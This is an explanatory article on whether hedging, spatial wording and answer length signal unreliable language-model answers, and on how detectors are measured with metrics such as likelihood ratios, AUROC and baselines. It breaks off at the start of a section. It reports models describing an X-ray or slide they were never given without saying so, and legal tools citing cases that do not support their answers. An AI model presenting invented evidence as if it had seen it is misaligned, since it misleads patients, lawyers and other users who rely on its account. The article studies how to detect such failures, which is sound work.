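# Hedging, spatial language and other features of wording as signs of unreliable model answers

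## What counts as an unreliable answer, and what its wording can show

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. People ask these models about medicine, law, schoolwork and much else, and some of the answers are wrong or unsupported. Most readers see only the finished text, so they judge it by its wording, including whether it hedges, how much concrete detail it gives and how long it is. Researchers have tested whether these features separate bad answers from good ones. Their results depend heavily on what they count as a bad answer, and they have not agreed on a definition.

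### One missing X-ray

If a patient asks a chatbot to interpret a chest X-ray and the upload fails without warning, the model receives only the question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 this kind of request with no image attached. GPT-5 returned a radiology report in the standard format and didn't mention that the image was missing. The report described a heart of normal size, clear lungs and no fluid around them, and ended with "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality detected on this radiograph."

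The medical conclusion could still be true, since the patient may have healthy lungs. Whether an answer is correct is separate from whether it is based on the evidence it cites, and the wording "The lungs are clear" is compatible with any combination of the two.

| | The answer rests on the image | The answer does not rest on the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The X-ray arrives, the model reads it, and the patient's lungs are clear. | The upload fails, the model reports clear lungs anyway, and the patient happens to have clear lungs. |
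| **Incorrect** | A clerk attaches another patient's X-ray. The model describes it accurately, but this patient has pneumonia. | The upload fails, the model reports clear lungs, and the patient has pneumonia. |

If the same sentence can appear in all four cells, a reader cannot tell from the sentence alone which cell it came from, so no test based on wording can be perfect. An imperfect test may still work, because ungrounded answers might use certain words more often than grounded answers do. The only way to find out is to count how often those words appear in each kind of answer.

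In legal research, too, an answer can be correct without being supported by its source. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools sold to lawyers, gives the example of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. An answer of yes that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, is correct and grounded. The same answer is still correct if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, but that case does not support it. The study also found unsupported citations in the tools it tested. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case that a different judge had decided, so a lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

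### Errors, mirages and hallucinations

A *factual error* is a claim that is false of the world, whatever the model had to go on. An *ungrounded answer* is one that does not rest on the evidence it cites, and it may still be correct. (*Hallucination-Free?* uses "ungrounded" more narrowly, for a correct answer with no citation at all, and has the separate word "misgrounded" for the *Miranda* case.)

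Asadi and colleagues introduced the term *mirage* for what GPT-5 did with the X-ray. A mirage is an answer in which a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text, describes or relies on an image it was never given, without disclosing that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues distinguish this from the ordinary invention of details, such as a made-up citation in an otherwise real essay. In a mirage, the model makes up the whole situation, and the details within it can be right or wrong. Other researchers use the term slightly more broadly. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) includes answers to a blank image or an unrelated scan. *Mirage Probes* (2026) applies the term even when the model received the right image but may have ignored it. The output alone cannot show whether the model ignored the image, so the study infers this by comparing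 the model's answers with and without it.

*Hallucination* is the hardest of these words to define. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), it means a vivid perception with no outside stimulus in psychiatry, and some critics object to applying it to programs that perceive nothing and are indifferent to truth. Its technical meaning has also changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then used it for any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. With general-purpose chatbots, it increasingly came to mean a fluent statement that is factually false.

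The same answer can count as a hallucination under one of these meanings and as correct under another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that every study state what it treats as the truth, which part of that truth the model could see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. The most useful general definition of a hallucination is a false or unsupported claim stated as if it were known.

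### Why the definition can decide the result

For hedging, the most important dispute over the definition is whether a hallucination must be stated "as if it were known". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They found that 35% of the papers defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, however confidently the model stated it, 21% counted output unfaithful to a supplied document, and the remaining 4% counted output that contradicts itself.

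Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Twenty-three said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. The sample is small, but the respondents answered before seeing the definition that Kim and colleagues favor, and a gap of 23 to 4 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues define a hallucination strictly, as a confident incorrect response, where "confident" means only that the response does not openly express uncertainty. They put refusals to answer and replies like "I am not sure but maybe ..." in a separate category, "expressed uncertainty", because an unsure reply warns the reader, unlike a confident error.

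An invented example shows how the definition of an unreliable answer affects a test of hedging. Suppose that of 250 answers, 100 are correct, 100 contain a false claim, and 50 make no claim and only say something like "I'm not sure." Ten of the correct answers and ten of the false ones contain a hedge. Among the answers that make a claim, hedges therefore don't help identify the false ones, because they appear in 10% of both groups.

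Now suppose a study takes the same answers but counts every one that isn't correct as a hallucination. This adds the 50 unsure replies to the false answers, so hedges appear in 60 of 150 hallucinations (40%) but only 10% of correct answers. Hedging then looks like a decent sign of hallucination, but only because the study counted the unsure replies as hallucinations. Under the strict definition, only 90 of the same answers count, the false ones without a hedge, so no hedged answer can be a hallucination.

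Neither outcome is a discovery about language models. The problem affects existing hallucination detectors, which flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors when Kim and colleagues re-ran them. The term "mirage" has the same problem. Asadi and colleagues count an answer as a mirage only if it shows no uncertainty, so the lack of hedging in mirages follows from the definition and is not a finding.

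Researchers can keep the cue separate from the outcome by first deciding whether each answer is true, or whether it is grounded, without regard to its phrasing, and counting the hedges afterwards. "Factual error" and "ungrounded answer" are therefore safer labels than "hallucination" for testing a cue. Hedges still complicate the judgement because they change the claim itself. If a model describes a lesion as "likely benign" and the lesion proves malignant, researchers may disagree about whether the model was wrong. Liu and colleagues treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims, and they leave the second outside their definition unless it is specific enough to check, as "70% likely" is. Others may mark "likely benign" as an error. If a study does not report its rule for such cases, readers cannot tell how much of its result comes from the rule.

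### What the reader has, and what the reader lacks

A reader with only the answer can examine its words, length and structure, meaning the order of its parts and any headings or lists. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or word fragment), and its operator may be able to read these token probabilities. The operator may also have the activations, the numbers inside the network as it works. Anyone with access to the model can sample repeatedly, asking the same question again to see whether the answer stays the same. Someone with the source document or image can check the answer directly.

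Comparing answers can reveal a problem that isn't visible in any one of them. Asadi and colleagues asked several models to identify the tissue on a microscope slide without attaching the slide. GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each with textbook detail, and either answer reads well on its own.

Readers of everyday chatbot answers seldom have the sources in front of them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analyzed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. The chatbot's answer invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of these exchanges and included an explicit web address in 1.33%. The gap is very wide, but the exact ratio deserves little weight, because the saved conversations may have lost links that users saw on screen and the figures rely on automatic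 matching of word patterns. A phrase like "according to the agency's official notice" doesn't give the reader the notice itself. In the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, which Biswas and Lin recall, lawyers filed court decisions that an AI system had made up in the wording of real ones, and the court sanctioned them.

### Surface features, and how word counts go wrong

A *surface feature* is a property of an answer that anyone can determine from its text alone, such as its length or the number of hedges or spatial words it contains. Token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers are not surface features.

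A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "might", "probably" or "I think". Lakoff brought the term into linguistics and used it more broadly in *Hedges* (1973). According to Kamiński in the journal *Lexikos*, Lakoff's hedges made things "fuzzier or less fuzzy", so "par excellence" in "a robin is a bird par excellence" also counted. Later linguists such as Ken Hyland tied the word to uncertainty and tentativeness, which is the sense that matters for judging answers.

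Ulinski and Hirschberg (2019), in *Crowdsourced Hedge Term Disambiguation*, compiled a list of 117 potential hedges. Some express the speaker's stance toward a claim ("I think the ball is blue"), while others make the claim itself less precise ("The ball is sort of blue"). They are only potential hedges because a word like "appear" is a hedge in "the problem appears to be a bug" but not in "a man suddenly appeared in the doorway". Ulinski and Hirschberg had crowd workers judge whether the listed terms were hedges in 20,683 uses from forum posts. About fifty terms were hedges in all or nearly all of their uses. The proportion for the other terms varied widely, and some were hardly ever hedges.

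"May" can express uncertainty, as in "the tumor may have spread", or give permission, as in "you may eat after the scan". *Quirk or Palmer* (2022), a study of English modal verbs, labels 128 uses of "may" as possibility and 19 as permission. "Might" is much less ambiguous, with 324 uses labeled as possibility and one as permission. A count of "may" in medical answers could therefore include instructions to patients as well as doubts about diagnoses.

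Looking up words in a list can mistake confidence for hedging. The list of 117 terms includes "completely" and "sure", because "that isn't completely true" and "I'm not sure" are hedges. A program that simply looks up words would therefore find two hedges in "I am completely sure you will win". Ulinski, Benjamin and Hirschberg (2018), in *Using Hedge Detection to Improve Committed Belief Tagging*, measured how such errors affect a program that sorts statements by how firmly the writer believed them. For statements the writer held to be only possibly true, the program's F-measure, a score out of 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms, was 23.7 without information about hedges. Adding hedges found by simple word lookup raised the score to 26.0, and using grammar and context to throw out false hedges raised it to 30.4. The exact gains are uncertain because there were only 193 such statements.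 Even the best version did poorly at telling how committed a writer was, which is easier than telling whether the writer was right.

*Spatial language* means words for location, direction and arrangement, such as "left of", "upper lobe" or "in the background". A spatial word typically locates one thing relative to a landmark, as "in" does in "a nodule in the upper lobe". Some of these words also have non-spatial meanings. "Left" is a direction in "the left lung" but a verb in "the patient left the clinic", "right" can mean "correct", and "over" means "more than" in "over forty patients".

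Word-counting software often ignores such differences. In *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, Hunter and Grant (2025) checked by hand the output of Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a popular program that assigns words to psychological categories without regard to context or part of speech. In some categories its precision fell to 49.6%, so about half the words it flagged did not belong there. Its recall fell as low as 41.7%, so it missed more than half of the words that did belong. Hunter and Grant studied posts by eight users of an extremist forum and deliberately searched for failures, so their figures don't apply to spatial words in chatbot answers. But the figures are a reason to ask whether anyone checked the counts in any study that counts words.

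### The everyday advice

Common advice about spotting unreliable answers from their wording is contradictory. Chatbot users are often told to distrust smooth confidence and suspiciously specific detail, but there is also respectable advice that hedging betrays ignorance and that rich detail shows somebody really looked. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to estimate the size of a crowd in a photograph that did not exist, it answered that there were "ninety-eight people in the image". A model that had a real photograph and counted properly would also give an exact number.

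Both sets of advice are hypotheses. The first predicts that, among answers to comparable questions, those without hedges are wrong more often than those with them, and those full of places and numbers are ungrounded more often than plain ones. The second predicts the reverse. It is also possible that neither feature is related to reliability. A striking example like the ninety-eight people cannot show which of these is true without sound answers to compare it with.

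## How to measure what a cue tells you

Suppose a cue appears in 60% of a model's wrong answers and 30% of its right ones. The cue could be a hedge, a spatial word or a length above some limit, since the arithmetic is the same for any yes/no cue. It is also the same if a researcher sorts answers by whether they are grounded instead of whether they are true. If the model gives 1,000 answers and 400 of them are wrong, the cue appears in 240 of the wrong answers and 180 of the 600 right ones.

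| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cue present** | 240 | 180 | 420 |
| **Cue absent** | 160 | 420 | 580 |
| **Total** | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of wrong answers that have the cue. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of right answers that have it. In symbols, where P means probability and the vertical bar means "given that":

TPR = P(cue | wrong) = 240/400 = 0.60

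FPR = P(cue | right) = 180/600 = 0.30

A perfect cue would have a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.

### Why a significant difference does not make a detector

A significance test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the cue and the errors were unrelated. If a cue appears in 60% of 50 wrong answers and 30% of 50 right ones, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 200, which most researchers would call significant. With the same percentages and 5,000 answers of each kind, chance is no longer a serious explanation, but the cue is no better at detecting errors. It still misses four in ten wrong answers and flags three in ten right ones.

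A large sample can also make a trivial gap statistically significant. If a cue appears in 32% of 20,000 wrong answers and 30% of 20,000 right ones, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 50,000 times. Averages have the same problem. Suppose wrong answers average 210 words and right ones 200, and lengths in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 words. A large study would easily detect the difference, but a randomly chosen wrong answer would be longer than a randomly chosen right one only 53% of the time.

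Medical researchers have long had this problem with markers for disease. They often report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of having the marker among sick and healthy people: TPR/(1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR)/FPR. *Limitations of the Odds Ratio* (Pepe, Janes and colleagues, 2005) showed that a marker with an odds ratio of 3, a strong association by the usual standards, catches only about 25% of the sick if it flags 10% of the healthy. The invented cue has an odds ratio of 3.5. In one of the paper's examples, a second blood marker for pancreatic cancer was significantly associated with the disease even after accounting for the first (p = 0.002), but adding it raised the share of cancers detected only from 68% to 71% at a false-positive rate of 5%.

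*Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (2015) also shows that highly predictive variables don't necessarily look highly significant, so a small study that finds no significant difference hasn't ruled out a useful cue.

### From a cue to the chance of an error

The *likelihood ratio* is the number of times more common the cue is among wrong answers than among right ones:

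LR+ = TPR/FPR = 0.60/0.30 = 2

A reader also needs the *base rate*, P(wrong), to turn the likelihood ratio into the chance that a particular answer is wrong. The base rate is the share of all answers that are wrong, with or without the cue. The odds of an error are the probability that an answer is wrong divided by the probability that it isn't. Multiplying the odds before seeing the cue by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after seeing it. With a base rate of 40%, the odds start at 0.4/0.6, or 2 to 3. A likelihood ratio of 2 doubles them to 4 to 3, which is a probability of 57%.

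That probability is also the cue's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Writing b for the base rate:

Precision = P(wrong | cue) = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)) = 240/420 = 57%

Now suppose the model improves and only 5% of its answers are wrong, while the cue stays as common as before among both wrong and right answers. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong, and 30 of those have the cue. But 285 of the 950 right answers also have it, so precision falls to 30/315, or 9.5%. A reader who distrusted every answer with the cue would be mistaken about nine times in ten.

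The absence of the cue is evidence too, and it has its own likelihood ratio:

LR− = (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR) = 0.40/0.70 = 0.57

At the 40% base rate, 160 of the 580 answers without the cue are wrong, or 28%. At the 5% base rate, 2.9% of answers without the cue are wrong. An answer without the cue is therefore somewhat more reliable than average, but at the 5% base rate its reliability comes mostly from the model's low error rate. By the rough guidelines in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, a likelihood ratio of 2 is on the border between a "minimal" and a "small" increase in the likelihood of disease, and 0.57 is a minimal decrease.

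*The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) describes a blood-sugar test with the same 60% true-positive rate as the invented cue but a false-positive rate of only 5%. The test's likelihood ratio is 12, and a positive result raises the probability of diabetes from 10% to 57%. The invented cue would raise a 10% chance of error to 18%. A cue's false-positive rate, which is how often it appears in sound answers, can matter more than its true-positive rate.

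### AUROC and mutual information

Many cues are scores instead of yes/no properties, such as the number of hedges per hundred words. Each cut-off for such a score gives a different TPR and FPR, and plotting all the pairs produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *AUROC* is the area under it. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half:

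AUROC = P(S_wrong > S_right) + ½ P(S_wrong = S_right)

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A value below 0.5 means that the cue is more typical of right answers.

With a yes/no cue, ties are common. In the worked example, the wrong answer has the cue and the right one lacks it in 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of pairs. Both have it in 18% and neither has it in 28%, so 46% of pairs are ties and contribute 23%. The total is 0.65. The same steps with symbols in place of numbers reduce to a short formula:

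AUROC = (1 + TPR − FPR)/2 = (1 + 0.60 − 0.30)/2 = 0.65

AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing detectors. The invented cue scores 0.65 whether 40% or 5% of answers are wrong, although its precision differs sixfold between the two cases. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), 76.5% of one model's answers were hallucinations. A detector called RadFlag ranked the model's answers worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.37, yet its precision averaged over the possible cut-offs was about 73%. Random scores would have reached about 76.5%.

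*Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about whether an answer is wrong once the reader knows whether the cue is present. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The formula compares how often each combination of cue c and correctness w occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated:

I = Σ P(c, w) × log₂[P(c, w) / (P(c) × P(w))]

The sum runs over the four inner cells of the first table. At a 40% base rate, the reader starts with 0.97 bits of uncertainty and the cue removes 0.064 of them, about 7%. At a 5% base rate, it removes 0.013 of 0.29 bits. Mutual information is zero only if the cue and the errors are completely unrelated, so it can detect patterns that AUROC misses, such as when very short and very long answers both tend to be wrong. It doesn't show whether the cue makes an error more or less likely.

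### Ordering answers for review and certifying one

A system can use a suspicion score to decide when to answer at all. This is *selective prediction*: the system answers only when the score is good enough and otherwise declines or passes the question to a person. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. For a suspicion score S and a cut-off t:

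Coverage = P(S ≤ t)

Selective risk = P(wrong | S ≤ t)

If the system in the worked example withholds every answer that has the cue, coverage is 58% and selective risk is 28%, down from 40% when it withholds nothing. That is still too high for a clinic that can tolerate only one error in a hundred, and because the cue is either present or absent, there is no stricter threshold to try. The cue could still help an editor who has time to check 420 of the 1,000 answers. Checking the 420 that have the cue would uncover 240 errors, compared with about 168 if the editor picked 420 at random.

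*ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) warns that AUROC can mislead for yes/no predictors, which have only one threshold. Three invented cues show how much cues with the same AUROC can differ. The percentages assume a base rate of 40%.

| TPR | FPR | AUROC | Flagged answers that are wrong | Unflagged answers that are wrong | Coverage if flagged answers are withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
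| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 57% | 28% | 58% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.65 | 100% | 32% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 49% | 0% | 18% |

Only the cue in the bottom row can prove an answer right, and it does so for fewer than one answer in five. The cue in the middle row can prove an answer wrong, but its absence is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

Real scores, too, can rank answers usefully without certifying that any are correct. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested a score based on agreement between repeated answers from four small models. It had an AUROC of 0.638 over 600 answers, of which roughly 57% were wrong. Of the eighth of answers the score rated most suspicious, 73% were wrong, so it makes sense to review those first, but so were 36% of the eighth it rated safest. Detectors also miss most hallucinations when false alarms are strictly limited. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*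 (Itkin, 2026), which allowed one false alarm per hundred non-hallucinated tokens, every detector caught fewer than a third of the points where a hallucination began.

### How pooling creates or hides a difference

Suppose the 1,000 answers in the worked example cover two topics, tax law and geography. The model makes many more mistakes about tax law, and its tax answers also contain the cue more often, whether they are right or wrong.

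| | Wrong answers with the cue | Right answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Tax law** | 224 of 320 (70%) | 84 of 120 (70%) |
| **Geography** | 16 of 80 (20%) | 96 of 480 (20%) |
| **Both topics** | 240 of 400 (60%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |

The bottom row shows the original cue, with a likelihood ratio of 2 and an AUROC of 0.65. Within each topic, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the AUROC is 0.5. The cue only identifies tax questions, and a reader who has seen the question already knows its topic. Topic is a *confound*, a third factor that produces the link between the cue and the errors. Pooling answers from two models can produce a similar link if the less accurate model uses the cue more.

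Pooling can also conceal a useful cue. Suppose a hard topic has 150 wrong and 50 right answers, and the cue appears in 40% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. An easy topic has 50 wrong and 150 right answers, and the cue appears in 80% of the wrong ones and 60% of the right ones. The cue is more common among wrong answers in both topics, but in the pooled set it appears in 100 of 200 wrong answers and 100 of 200 right ones. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates this problem in pooled AUROCs to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend disappears or reverses when groups are combined. Its main figure is the average over its separate test sets.

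Such reversals also occur in real data. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) reanalyzed one language model's 11,019 answers to four sets of questions, using 35 different uncertainty scores. In half of the data, they found 239 pairs of scores in which one beat the other on every set. For 66 of these pairs, some mixture of the four sets reversed their order. The exact number is tentative because it depends on how the answers are marked. Of 62 reversals first identified in the other half of the data, only 13 held up in this half under all three ways of judging correctness.

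### Repeated questions

In many studies, a model answers the same question several times. The pooling problem then arises again, with each question as its own group. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten get a certainty score of 1. One answer to the second is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5, so the score doesn't help you choose between two answers to the same question.

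Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a weighted average:

Pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same question. If a study collects one answer per question, λ is zero and the pooled figure does not directly measure how right and wrong answers to the same question differ. Bulut rebuilt a published probe (a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations) that predicts from the first four tokens whether a solution to a mathematics problem will be correct. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849. When Bulut applied it to 22 problems with 256 attempts each and compared only attempts at the same problem, the AUROC fell to 0.496, because its predictions had mostly reflected how hard the problem was.

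The remedy is item-level analysis, in which researchers compare right and wrong answers to the same question, then average the results over questions. Whether they need it depends on how the cue will be used. A cue that only shows which questions the model is likely to get wrong is useful to someone deciding which ones to send to an expert, but it can't help a student choose between two conflicting answers to one homework problem.

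### How certain the estimate is

A *confidence interval* gives a range of values compatible with the data. For the invented cue, 50 wrong and 50 right answers give an AUROC of 0.65 with a 95% interval from about 0.56 to 0.74. With 5,000 of each, the interval narrows to between 0.64 and 0.66. Researchers often obtain intervals by *bootstrapping*. They draw thousands of random samples from their own data, allowing repeats within each sample, and recalculate the AUROC for each one. If the data include several answers per question, they should draw whole questions, as Bulut did. Ten answers to one question carry less information than one answer to each of ten questions, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow.

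The number of answers of the rarer kind, right or wrong, limits the precision of the estimate. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), two small models answered 200 trivia questions each and got only 5 and 12 right. The resulting intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide, so the best detector's lead over the runner-up for one model, 0.836 against 0.723, was not statistically reliable. Cherif's agreement score reached 0.932 on commonsense questions, but only 5 of those 200 answers were wrong.

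In a *permutation test*, researchers shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among the answers many times and recalculate the AUROC after each shuffle. The share of shuffles that match or beat the real AUROC estimates how often chance would produce one at least that high. *PARALLAX* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, instead shuffles the test labels 30 times and treats an average AUROC near 0.5 as reassuring. That check is nearly useless, because random labels give an average of 0.5 for any fixed set of scores. Comparing the real AUROC with the spread of the shuffled ones would be informative, but 30 shuffles are too few to show a probability below about 3%.

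Researchers must also shuffle labels within each group in the data. If they shuffled labels across all 1,000 tax and geography answers, the cue would pass easily because it is linked to errors in the pooled set. The link would vanish if they shuffled only within each topic.

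## What a baseline comparison can and cannot prove

A detector can reach a high AUROC by measuring answer length, recognizing the topic or picking up a quirk in the dataset's construction. To rule out these explanations, researchers compare the detector with a *baseline*, a method that is deliberately simple or uninformed. A simple text classifier sets a minimum score that a more complex detector has to beat. A model without access to the evidence shows what anyone could write or guess without it. Matched pairs hold topic, length or phrasing constant. These designs support different conclusions, and researchers sometimes claim more than their comparison can show.

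### A text classifier as the floor

Many detectors are probes that read a model's activations. Activations also carry information about wording, so a probe may be responding only to length or vocabulary. A classifier given only the words shows how well wording alone predicts unreliable answers.

The usual choice is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word. In its basic form, the number for word w in text d is

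TF-IDF(w, d) = (number of times w occurs in d) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain w. A word that appears in every text, such as "the", gets log 1 = 0, while a rare word counts for a lot. Word order and meaning play no part.

Researchers use these numbers to compare two texts by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. They also use them to train a classifier that scores one text at a time. The classifier learns a weight for each word from labeled examples, positive if the word is more typical of wrong answers, and adds up the weighted numbers to get a suspicion score.

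If a complex detector clearly beats the text classifier, it is using information the classifier misses. That information could be a sign of whether the model knew the answer, or it could be subtler wording that a better text classifier would catch. If the detector only matches the classifier, its score is no evidence that it uses anything beyond wording, though it might.

The floor matters most to a reader who has only the text, because it measures how much the wording alone reveals about whether an answer is wrong. But a high floor may reflect the dataset more than the behavior of language models. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) sort hallucination benchmarks by where the errors come from. Natural benchmarks collect mistakes that models made in ordinary use. Semi-natural ones provoke real mistakes, for instance by withholding a document the model needs. Synthetic ones contain deliberately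 produced errors. HaluEval, one of the most popular benchmarks, is synthetic because ChatGPT was instructed to write its false answers.

### A near-perfect score from text alone

*PARALLAX* compares 22 detection methods on 12 models and six datasets, but it tests all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B. It tests just four methods on the other 11 models, using two datasets. For HaluEval, the medical set MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions, the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. *PARALLAX* treats the answers in the other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as freely generated.

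Its text baseline has an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. *PARALLAX* concludes that much of the apparent progress in hallucination detection comes from differences in the supplied texts and not from anything inside the models. The baseline has this formula:

s = cos(TF-IDF of the hallucinated answer, TF-IDF of the reference answer)

The formula gives one number for a pair of answers, but an AUROC needs a separate score for each answer, and *PARALLAX* does not explain how to get from one to the other. Scoring every answer by its similarity to the reference would give an AUROC of 1.00 on every dataset, because the reference would always score 1 and an answer with different words would score less. The published figures are lower, so the calculation must have been different. Any version of it needs the reference answer, and a reader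 who had that would not need a detector. The 0.98 therefore doesn't measure how well an answer's wording alone shows that it is unreliable.

The result for freely generated answers is even less clear. A diagram in *PARALLAX* shows the text baseline at about 0.50 for these answers, which would be no better than guessing, but the detailed results list 0.77 for HaluBench and no value for RAGTruth.

Better evidence for the artifact comes from an experiment that doesn't depend on the formula. DRIFT, a probe introduced in *PARALLAX*, uses changes in activations between layers of the network. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the questions. The artifact may not explain the whole drop, since a model's own mistakes are probably subtler than ones ChatGPT invented on request. Even so, 0.96 is clearly a poor guide to ordinary use. The ready-made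 answers didn't help every method, since SAPLMA, an older probe that uses a single layer, scored only 0.54 on them.

On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. On RAGTruth they scored 0.47 and 0.46, no better than guessing. *PARALLAX* reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its results include scores of 0.78 and 0.39. It also gives DRIFT's score on MedHallu as 0.55 in one place and 0.89 in another, so its exact figures deserve little weight.

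Another problem with the HaluBench result is that 10,000 of the dataset's 14,900 answers come from HaluEval, so most of the answers were not freely generated.

### A classifier that sees only the answer

Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, trained a TF-IDF classifier on single words and pairs of neighboring words from the answers. The classifier had no access to the question or the source document, but it reached an AUROC of 0.842 on HaluBench.

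Much of this came from length. In the HaluEval part, faithful answers are mostly short names and hallucinated ones are mostly long sentences. If the question is where a singer was born, a faithful answer might be "Leeds" and a hallucinated one "The singer was born in the city of Manchester." Word count alone separates the two with an AUROC of 0.970 on these 10,000 answers.

Volodichev and colleagues removed the difference in length by keeping equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated HaluEval answers at every word count. This left only 1,108 of the 10,000 answers, and length alone then had an AUROC of 0.500. The TF-IDF classifier's AUROC fell to 0.663 on the whole filtered dataset. The table compares it with two detectors that use a language model, Qwen3-8B, to process the source, the question and the answer. One is a probe on the model's activations, and the other uses seven statistics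 of its attention, which describe how strongly the model draws on each part of the earlier text as it processes the answer.

| AUROC | HaluBench, unfiltered | HaluBench, filtered | RAGTruth QA | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in words | 0.727 | 0.580 | 0.702 | 0.574 |
| TF-IDF, answer only | 0.842 | 0.663 | 0.726 | 0.658 |
| Seven attention statistics | – | 0.660 | 0.856 | 0.645 |
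| Activation probe | – | 0.846 | 0.862 | 0.804 |

The baseline for the HaluBench probes in *PARALLAX* is therefore closer to 0.84 than to 0.50. This reduces the probes' lead from about 0.41 to about 0.07, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples.

Activation probes do better in the fairer test, beating the text classifier by 0.18 on filtered HaluBench. This is probably because Qwen3-8B processes the source, so its activations can reflect a mismatch with the answer, whereas the text classifier has nothing to compare the answer with. The seven attention statistics had the same access to the source, yet they did no better than word counts on filtered HaluBench and TRIVIA+.

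RAGTruth QA is the most informative dataset here for a reader who has only the text. Its errors arose naturally as six language models answered questions from supplied passages, and human experts marked the unsupported parts. Wording alone gives an AUROC of 0.726, mostly because hallucinated answers tend to be longer. This is well above guessing but far too weak to certify an answer. Some of the signal may come from pooling the six models, if they differ in both style and accuracy.

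It is surprising that DRIFT and SAPLMA failed on RAGTruth in *PARALLAX* if word counts can reach an AUROC of 0.726. *PARALLAX* used a sample of 500 answers, about 100 of them for testing. By a rough calculation, that gives a margin of about 0.12 on either side of an AUROC near 0.5, so chance alone doesn't explain the gap. The sample also mixed news and question answering, and left only about 400 answers for training, compared with 3,921 in the study by Volodichev and colleagues.

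A single text baseline can score at chance even when the text carries a signal. If every wrong answer in a dataset began with "Certainly" and every right one with "Indeed", and they were otherwise alike, a score based on how many words an answer shares with its question would have an AUROC of 0.5, while a trained word classifier would have an AUROC of 1. Trained classifiers can miss signals too. Those that use TF-IDF or Naive Bayes, both simple methods based on word counts, would not detect a difference in the order of an answer's sentences. A result at chance is more convincing if researchers have tried several kinds of text baseline and checked that each can find a signal they planted.

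### A model that cannot have the evidence

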